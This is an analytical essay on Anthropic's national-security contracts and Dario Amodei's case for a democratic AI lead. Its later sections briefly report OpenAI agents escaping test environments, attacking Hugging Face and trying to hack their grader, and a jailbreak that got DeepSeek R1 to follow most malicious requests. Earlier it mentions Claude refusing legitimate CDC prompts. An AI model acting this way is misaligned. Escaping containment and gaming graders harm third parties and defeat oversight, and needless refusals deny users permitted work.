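# Anthropic's case that supporting democracies' national security is responsible AI work

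## What work has Anthropic done for defense and intelligence agencies, and on what terms?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use for writing, research, programming and office work. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded the company in 2021 to build advanced AI safely. Since 2024 it has supplied Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies, including the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

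Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that defense and intelligence work is part of the company's safety mission because democracies must lead in AI and have it for their own defense. Some critics fear that this argument feeds an arms race, and others object to any military work. Most public information about the work comes from Anthropic's announcements. Court papers from 2026 onward are more exact about who has used Claude and under what rules.

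### The company, its model and its rules

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors may weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* says the company exists to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the 2021 certificate of incorporation, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the goal was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither version mentions national security or rules it out.

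According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and sales. The company hopes its competitors will then have to match its safety practices, which it calls a "race to the top".

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to produce answers. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its lawsuits against the government, Anthropic acknowledges that a model draws each answer from a range of probable ones, so the same question can get two different replies, and either may be wrong but sound confident. With access to tools, Claude can also act as an agent that searches, writes and runs code, and carries out long tasks with little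 supervision. Anthropic accepts that this use carries higher risks.

The strongest versions of Claude are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running such models takes a great deal of compute, or chips and computing time. Compute is also a foreign policy issue because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had argued for strong controls and had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

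Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bars ordinary customers from using Claude to design weapons, run targeting software, track people without their consent or manage a battlefield. Anthropic's staff look for violations and can suspend accounts. The company may, however, agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harms, and its defense work depends on that judgment.

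### June 2024: exceptions for intelligence analysis

According to the complaint, Anthropic began preparing for government work in 2023 by signing up cloud companies as partners and applying for federal security approvals. It took its first public step in June 2024, when it put its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models on Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies and on Amazon's cloud service for government customers.

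At the same time, it announced contractual exceptions to the usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military action. The rest of the policy stayed in force, including its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 on Anthropic's scale of AI risk, so a more dangerous model would have needed a new decision.

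Anthropic said at the time that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens and "promote peace and security", and that early warning of an attack could leave time for diplomacy. It did not mention competition with China or any need for military superiority.

The announcement did not name any agency that had signed up. Firmer evidence of use came two years later, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in the lawsuit that the complaint had opened. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) listed as undisputed that US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic dates its support for "American warfighters" to June 2024.

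### November 2024: Palantir and Amazon Web Services

Five months later, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on classified systems. Palantir sells data-analysis software, mainly to governments and militaries.

Anthropic supplied the models. Palantir supplied its AI Platform, the software through which officials would use them, and a secure environment that the Pentagon had already approved for classified data. AWS supplied the cloud and SageMaker, its service for running AI models. Amazon also had an interest in the deal as an investor in Anthropic. The ownership disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate case, lists AWS and Google as the only publicly held companies with 10% or more of Anthropic's stock.

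Palantir's environment held an Impact Level 6 rating. The Pentagon uses impact levels to sort cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold (Rice, 2018, *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*). Level 2 covers information the Pentagon has cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 covers classified information up to "secret", the grade below "top secret". A Level 6 provider must keep its equipment physically separate from unclassified systems, connect to the Pentagon's secret network, and employ US citizens with security clearances. *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (Department of Defense, 2025) has the same ceiling for Level 6.

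Kate Earle Jensen, then Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, justified the work on grounds of efficiency, saying Claude would help agencies process large amounts of complex data, which would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis" and help officials make decisions. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, spoke more bluntly of an "asymmetric AI advantage" for the US government and its allies.

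The two companies said little about actual use. They said Claude had become available in Palantir's platform that month. The one result they described came from an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That is evidence that the software worked in an office, but it has little bearing on intelligence analysis.

Anthropic had competitors in this market. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that Scale AI was already offering the Pentagon a version of Meta's Llama model called Defense Llama. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to allow Pentagon work, and that President Biden had issued a memorandum in October to speed up the use of AI in national security.

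### June 2025: Claude Gov

Until then, agencies had been using much the same models as everyone else, and those models sometimes refused legitimate government work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Anthropic built a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for U.S. national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four differences from the standard models: Claude Gov would "refuse less" when given classified material, and would better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public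 sector, said the company had built the models around these customers' operational needs and the "unique constraints" of classified settings. An unnamed person familiar with the product told the outlet that Claude Gov could run in top-secret environments, which would put it above Impact Level 6.

Anthropic said in June that agencies "at the highest level" of national security had already deployed the models, and the court later found that the Pentagon had been using them through partner platforms since March.

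Anthropic also said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Its safeguards after delivery are weaker, though. On the commercial service, automated systems look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change how the model behaves.

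The contractual terms had also loosened. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Of these, the 2024 exceptions had allowed only foreign intelligence analysis, and they had kept the ban on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic did not mention offensive cyber operations when it announced Claude Gov. Throughout, the Pentagon could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

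Anthropic told the appeals court that once a model is running on a military system, the company has no access to it, cannot directly see how people use it and has no technical means of enforcing these limits. It can shape the model before delivery, and the government then runs its own tests before using it. Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because the government was accusing it of wanting a veto over military operations. But the district court treated the lack of access as undisputed. Without access, Anthropic cannot interfere with an operation or check whether its customer is keeping to the contract.

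### July 2025: the $200 million agreement

Until the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had access to Claude through other companies. In July, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the military, signed its first direct agreement with Anthropic, a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million. That figure is a spending limit and does not show how much Anthropic received.

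The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three other leading American developers, Google, OpenAI and xAI (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). It wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out chains of tasks, for combat missions as well as for intelligence and office systems.

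Anthropic said it would do three kinds of work under the award. It would identify where frontier AI could help most and build prototypes for those uses, adapting them with the Pentagon's data. It would help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. It would also exchange technical findings with the Pentagon.

In the announcement, Anthropic also gave a reason it had not given a year earlier, that democracies must work together and keep their technological lead "to protect against authoritarian misuse". This is a short version of Amodei's 2024 "entente strategy", which proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and use it for military superiority.

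The results of the agreement are less clear. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic wrote that it had been scoping out ways for the Pentagon to use Claude, and that officials had called Claude the best option for some of the proposals. A prototype was to follow "eventually".

Anthropic's other government work was growing around the same time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research on nuclear weapons, planned to give more than 10,000 scientists and staff access to Claude. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The Pentagon's security agency had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The usage limits were already in place when Anthropic received the clearance, which the court took as a sign that the Pentagon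 had not seen them as a security risk.

### August 2025: the advisory council

On August 27, 2025, Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with 11 members, all listed in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*. They included two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester; Patrick Shanahan, acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. Two other members, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, had each run the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

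Anthropic said it formed the council to help the United States and "closely allied democracies" keep a lasting technological advantage. Members would suggest uses for AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would also help develop industry standards, so that the race to the top would extend to national security work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for the company to secure its place in a lucrative market. Both can be true, since people who know how agencies work can advise on standards and on sales.

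One council member, Richard Fontaine, also has a formal role in the company. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the board of directors and is supposed to keep the company to its public purpose. The other ten members advise, and Anthropic did not say that the council would have the power to approve or refuse any use of Claude.

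### How widely agencies were using Claude by early 2026

Amodei gave the fullest public list of uses in a February 2026 statement: intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations. These go well beyond the document review and data processing described in the 2024 press release. In the complaint, Anthropic cited press reports to say that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model, that it was the only one on the Pentagon's classified systems, and that the military was using it in its most important missions.

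Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on February 24, according to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute. It is hard to establish how much Claude contributed to any particular decision, because the work is classified and Anthropic cannot observe it.

The relationship broke down within days of that meeting, after the Pentagon demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

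## Why does Anthropic say democracies must lead in AI, and why should it supply them?

Amodei had been arguing publicly for this work for more than a year before the dispute with the Pentagon, most fully in two long essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what AI could do for health, poverty and government if all goes well. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the dangers of AI.

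Both essays concern what he calls "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He summarizes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he saw a decent chance that it would arrive within one or two years, and a very strong chance that it would within the next few.

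### The argument in seven premises

Amodei does not number his premises, and some appear in only one of the essays. In logical order, they are:

1. AI will not favor democracy by itself. Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. In a conflict AI can help either side, and better propaganda and surveillance suit autocrats. He recalled that US policymakers had once expected trade to liberalize China.

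2. AI removes a limit on repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse the worst ones. Amodei argued that an autocracy with powerful AI would not have this problem. It could use swarms of armed drones, surveillance that makes sense of every electronic message, and chatbots that shape a person's opinions over years. It could also ask AI for strategic advice, from what he called a "virtual Bismarck".

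3. A lead in AI can grow by itself. Each generation of AI can help design and train the next, so the leading country may pull further ahead. Amodei wants to make sure that an authoritarian country does not reach this stage first.

4. Only comparable AI can counter hostile AI. Drones might stop drones, and cyberdefense might keep up with attacks, but only if the defender's AI is about as smart and as numerous as the attacker's. Amodei likened a war without it to one "between humans and mice".

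5. Nuclear deterrence may fail. Powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never present a clear moment for a nuclear response. Amodei granted that none of this may be feasible, but thought the stakes too high to count on that.

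6. Democracies should therefore form a coalition and get ahead. This is the entente strategy of the 2024 essay. The coalition would secure its AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy (the carrot). Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the US program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. In time, even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to take the offer than to compete.

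7. AI companies must help. In 2024 Amodei wrote that the strategy would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments. In 2026 he gave the need to help democracies resist autocracies as the reason Anthropic supplies defense and intelligence agencies.

In a footnote, Amodei credited the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Not all RAND researchers favor trying to win. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes.

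### How well the premises hold up

Some evidence supports the claim about repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where the Chinese state has used facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities on a scale that human watchers could not manage. But police and guards still made the arrests and ran the camps, so this is evidence that AI makes enforcers more effective, not yet that a state can do without them.

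Amodei has changed his mind about how fast a lead might grow. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he wrote that AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might think because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. By January 2026, when AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, he wrote that this feedback loop had started, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. Much of the urgency depends on the feedback loop. If leads do not grow by themselves, a country a few months behind can catch up, and it matters less which country is first.

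The company's most concrete example of military value is Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. So even a lead of a few months can be valuable in cyber operations.

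The argument for a democratic lead is stronger as a case for defending democracies than as a plan for freeing people who live under autocracies. Amodei rejects a simple balance of power partly for those people's sake, because rival blocs with equal AI could each oppress their own populations, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Yet he also thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome inside China, and an American lead would not obviously prevent it. In 2024 he suggested that democracies could offer information and AI services that dictators cannot block, including an AI adviser for dissidents. In 2026 he added that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, but he did not explain how.

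### Which governments Amodei fears

Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power based on their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI and has an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He added that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

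Democracies with strong AI industries came second, because AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. Non-democratic countries that host large datacenters came third, because their governments could seize the datacenters. AI companies came fourth, which Amodei found "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of one.

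The left-wing magazine Current Affairs called this view of international relations "shockingly simplistic", with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. That is not quite fair to a writer who ranks democracies as the second-greatest danger and compares them to an immune system that can attack the body. But he worries mainly about what democracies might do to their own people, and says much less about what a democracy with overwhelming military superiority might do abroad. The magazine's complaint was partly about this second danger, since it objected that he was offering AI to the US military under a president who had "just invaded one sovereign country".

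### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Amodei's main policy demand, strict export controls on China, has stayed the same throughout. In January 2025, two weeks before President Trump returned to office, he argued for them in The Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) proposed that foreign datacenters meet verifiable security standards before receiving American chips. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware, and the largest datacenters to stay in the United States and its closest partner countries.

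Skeptics said that other countries would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's chips were much weaker than Nvidia's and that no significant cluster of them existed outside China. They quoted the head of ASML, the largest maker of chip-making machines, who expected the restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched US models that were 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing downward trend. The company reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, but he argued that powerful AI would take millions, which are far harder to smuggle.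 If China got that many, the world would be "bipolar", and China might then pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies would have powerful AI to themselves, at least for a time.

The emphasis also changed. The 2024 essay was about a coalition of democracies and the countries it could win over, while the op-ed was about America's advantage and expressed the hope that AI would "extend American military pre-eminence". This partly reflects the op-ed's audience, an incoming administration that cared more about American power than about alliances. But Anthropic's policy staff have used similar language. Tarun Chhabra, who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Chhabra (2025) also faulted the Biden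 administration for acting too slowly to extend the US lead. By June 2026 Amodei was writing about alliances again, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described his idea of cooperation as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

The incentive that the entente strategy offers China has shrunk. In early 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking requests about weapons. He called this a useful form of trade that should happen. Anthropic already barred access from within China, and in September 2025, according to Chhabra, it also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities headquartered there. A Chinese-owned drug company in Singapore would lose access along with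 a military supplier. Anthropic can argue that it has no reliable way to tell the two apart.

Amodei has also given different accounts of how the competition ends. In 2024 he hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the DeepSeek essay he thought a temporary lead might become durable. Yet he told Schneider at about the same time that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and that the world would eventually need some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. He did not think a plan to crush America's adversaries would work. In the spring, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he argued that whoever dominates AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". A two-year lead before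 negotiations is a much more modest goal than permanent dominance and would justify a more modest military program.

Anthropic's 2026 policy paper is closer to the modest version. It calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028 and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. In May 2026 Anthropic said US frontier models were "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, citing outside estimates that it called uncertain.

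Over the same period Amodei became more certain that democracies need AI weapons. He introduced the entente strategy in 2024 as "my current guess". In 2026 he wrote "I simply don't think there is any other way" about arming democracies with the tools to defeat autocracies.

### From leading to supplying

A country can lead in AI without any particular company selling to its military. Neither export controls nor Claude's quality depends on Anthropic's defense contracts. Amodei therefore needs further reasons for the last premise.

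His main argument is that democracies can answer autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily". A lead only in civilian products does not deter anyone. Anthropic says China's military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks.

Amodei gives special priority to democracies under attack, naming Ukraine and, because of cyberattacks, Taiwan. These are his most sympathetic examples, but they do not closely match Anthropic's contracts. The company's announced defense customers are American agencies, so Claude helps Ukraine or Taiwan through them only when the US government decides to help. Supplying the Pentagon also means supporting whatever other policies the government has at the time.

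He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". This may already be happening. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If the reports are accurate, Anthropic was providing staff as well as software three months after the Pentagon had formally labeled it a supply-chain risk.

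Another reason is that a safety-minded supplier can teach the government where AI fails. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon included an exchange of technical findings. But this benefit depends on the government wanting the help, and in February 2026 Amodei disclosed that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making AI more reliable for fully autonomous weapons.

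The Pentagon could get similar AI elsewhere, which weakens all of these reasons. It has agreements like Anthropic's with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei himself believes that AI companies are largely replaceable. He argued that nobody can stop the technology because if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". During the dispute, he promised to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider. If that move is easy, Anthropic adds little to the defense of democracy, although a hard move would mean that his promise offered the Pentagon less than it seemed to.

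Anthropic's best answer is that, by its own account, it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. For a while, then, agencies that wanted a frontier model for secret work had few or no alternatives, so Anthropic's contribution was real. That advantage shrinks as competitors arrive. But the case for staying out also weakens, because if another company would supply the military instead, a refusal by Anthropic would not keep AI out of it. Anthropic's choice then matters only to the extent that Claude differs from the next-best model, or that the two companies sell on different terms.

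Chhabra's statement about responsibility offers another answer to the objection that a competitor would do the job anyway. If companies have a duty to help defend their country, they have it even when a competitor is willing to step in. But that is a claim about patriotism, and it needs a separate defense from the argument that AI is uniquely dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Is the motive commercial?

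Critics suspect that the argument serves Anthropic's business interests. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* noted that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract. An opinion piece in the conservative Daily Wire accused the company of using export controls to justify regulation that would "entrench its own position". Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the entente strategy, raised the question of motive in *The Hopium Wars* but did not pursue it, remarking only that tobacco and oil companies had also produced creative arguments against regulation.

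The Pentagon's direct payments are too small to explain much of why Anthropic supplies it. The 2025 agreement has a $200 million ceiling, which averages $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have provided less than 2% of that revenue. A year later, quarterly revenue was $17 billion, and $25 million would have been about 0.15% of it.

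This calculation leaves out sales through partners such as Palantir, later contracts, and the goodwill of a government that decides on chips, energy and regulation. Goodwill is the more plausible commercial motive, because it could be worth far more than $200 million. But Anthropic has not acted as if goodwill mattered most. It publicly opposed the administration on AI regulation and chip sales, and in February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms despite the threat of the supply-chain-risk designation.

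The revenue Amodei says Anthropic gave up by cutting off Chinese-linked firms is also more than the Pentagon agreement could ever have paid, though he did not specify what period that revenue covers. But the cut-off helped Anthropic commercially. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of large-scale "distillation" (training their own models on the answers of American ones), and denying them Claude makes this harder. Export controls also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Because Anthropic benefits from these policies, its support for them is weak evidence that they are right, though this does not make its argument wrong.

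Anthropic's search for capital is harder to reconcile with its principles. In July 2025, two months before the cut-off, WIRED reported on a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that staying at the frontier would be difficult without the region's money. He still opposed building large training datacenters there, because a government could use them to gain military power. This fits his ranking of threats, in which such countries are dangerous because of the datacenters they host, since a passive investor does not control any chips. Even so, Anthropic would not risk its place at the frontier to avoid enriching these autocrats, though it was willing to lose several hundred million dollars to avoid serving others.

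## Does seeking a lead make AI safer, or the race more dangerous?

Anthropic also argues that an American lead would make AI safer. In its 2028 policy paper, it wrote that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. In Anthropic's view, a lead of 12 to 24 months would allow more time for precautions and give the United States more influence over AI safety in China.

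Critics reply that trying to get so far ahead makes the race dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) moved partway toward their position by calling for the whole industry to slow down, though only as much as democracies safely can.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic points to chips as evidence that a large lead is possible. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

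Chinese labs have stayed close anyway. Anthropic attributes this to distillation, smuggled chips, and American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' datacenters. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese labs can therefore use more compute than Huawei's chips provide.

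Anthropic also cites figures on Chinese labs' safety practices. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

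This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but it does not show that the size of a lead affects how careful labs are. By Anthropic's estimate, American models were several months ahead in May 2026, yet that summer OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's closest competitors are also American, so a two-year lead over China would not relieve the pressure from OpenAI or Google.

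There is better evidence that people cite China as a reason not to slow down. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warning that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. It also quotes President Trump, who resisted a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". But Trump said in the same remarks that the United States was already ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, so having a lead can also be a reason to hurry.

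### Tegmark: the winner may lose as well

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) is worthless if the leader cannot control what it builds. He defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds it before anyone knows how to control it. He thought AGI would probably arrive before the means to control it. He also argued that an American attempt to win would make China race too, and that both would cut corners.

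Tegmark instead proposes going full speed ahead with "tool AI", which people can control, and holding back AGI until its makers can offer numerical safety guarantees, as jet engine makers must. He expects governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. The United States and China could then press other countries to follow.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replied to this kind of argument by saying that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. With the right choices, he wrote, the risks can be "very small". He added that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts that careful work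 will be enough without really arguing for it.

The answer depends largely on whether an AI catastrophe or lasting authoritarianism is more likely. A commenter on Tegmark's post put Amodei's estimate of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he would put lasting authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody intervened. With numbers like these, it could make sense to accept some risk of losing control to keep autocracies from winning. If loss of control is the default outcome, as Tegmark thinks, accepting that risk makes no sense. The commenter's numbers are guesses, and they leave out Tegmark's point that racing raises the risk of an AI catastrophe.

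### The security dilemma

Even if American companies could control their AI, China would have reason to fear it. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one country takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe. The rivals cannot be sure the steps are defensive, so they speed up their own programs or strike before it is too late.

The entente strategy invites this reaction because it openly seeks military superiority. Two of Amodei's other premises make the reaction more likely. If a lead grows by itself, a rival that waits will fall further behind. If powerful AI might defeat nuclear deterrence, the rival may also fear losing its last protection.

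Bauschard (2026) writes in *The Race to What?* that an American lead in AI could look to Chinese leaders "like a closing window". The paper cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if those leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable.

Some Chinese reactions fit the theory. After Mythos Preview came out, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic quotes the remark to show how much the model matters, but it also shows how threatening an American lead can look from China. In September, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown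 plan a Cold War script*).

Anthropic answers that an overwhelming advantage deters aggression. It also points out that China's big chip programs began years before the export controls, which suggests that American restraint would not have prevented the competition. The second point is stronger, because deterrence works less well on a country that thinks it can't wait, which is the danger here. On the other hand, the Chinese reactions are only statements, and a government that wants American chips has an incentive to sound threatened.

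### Bauschard: a lead in what?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, objects that Amodei never explains what a country leads in, by how much, or for how long, though he does not want the United States to stop developing AI. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. To field drones, a country with a better model still needs people to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the equipment to the war.

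Anthropic had answered part of this in May. It described four fronts of competition: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability during the economic transition. It conceded that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. It also argued that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for cyberattacks, which need no factories, but a country could field drone swarms that quickly only if it already had the drones. Bauschard's objection therefore holds for drone swarms.

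Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will obey the state that owns it. This is not quite right, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, even if they did not, they could dominate democracies militarily. The passage is weak where it refers to "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", since much of the same essay is about American companies failing to prevent them.

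### Amodei's turn toward a slowdown

In 2024 the entente strategy called for "scaling quickly", and in May 2026 Anthropic still wanted to lock in a longer lead. By September Amodei wanted to slow down. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

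Amodei's proposal, pacing, would slow the growth of capabilities without halting it. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By Bauschard's account, Amodei said democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

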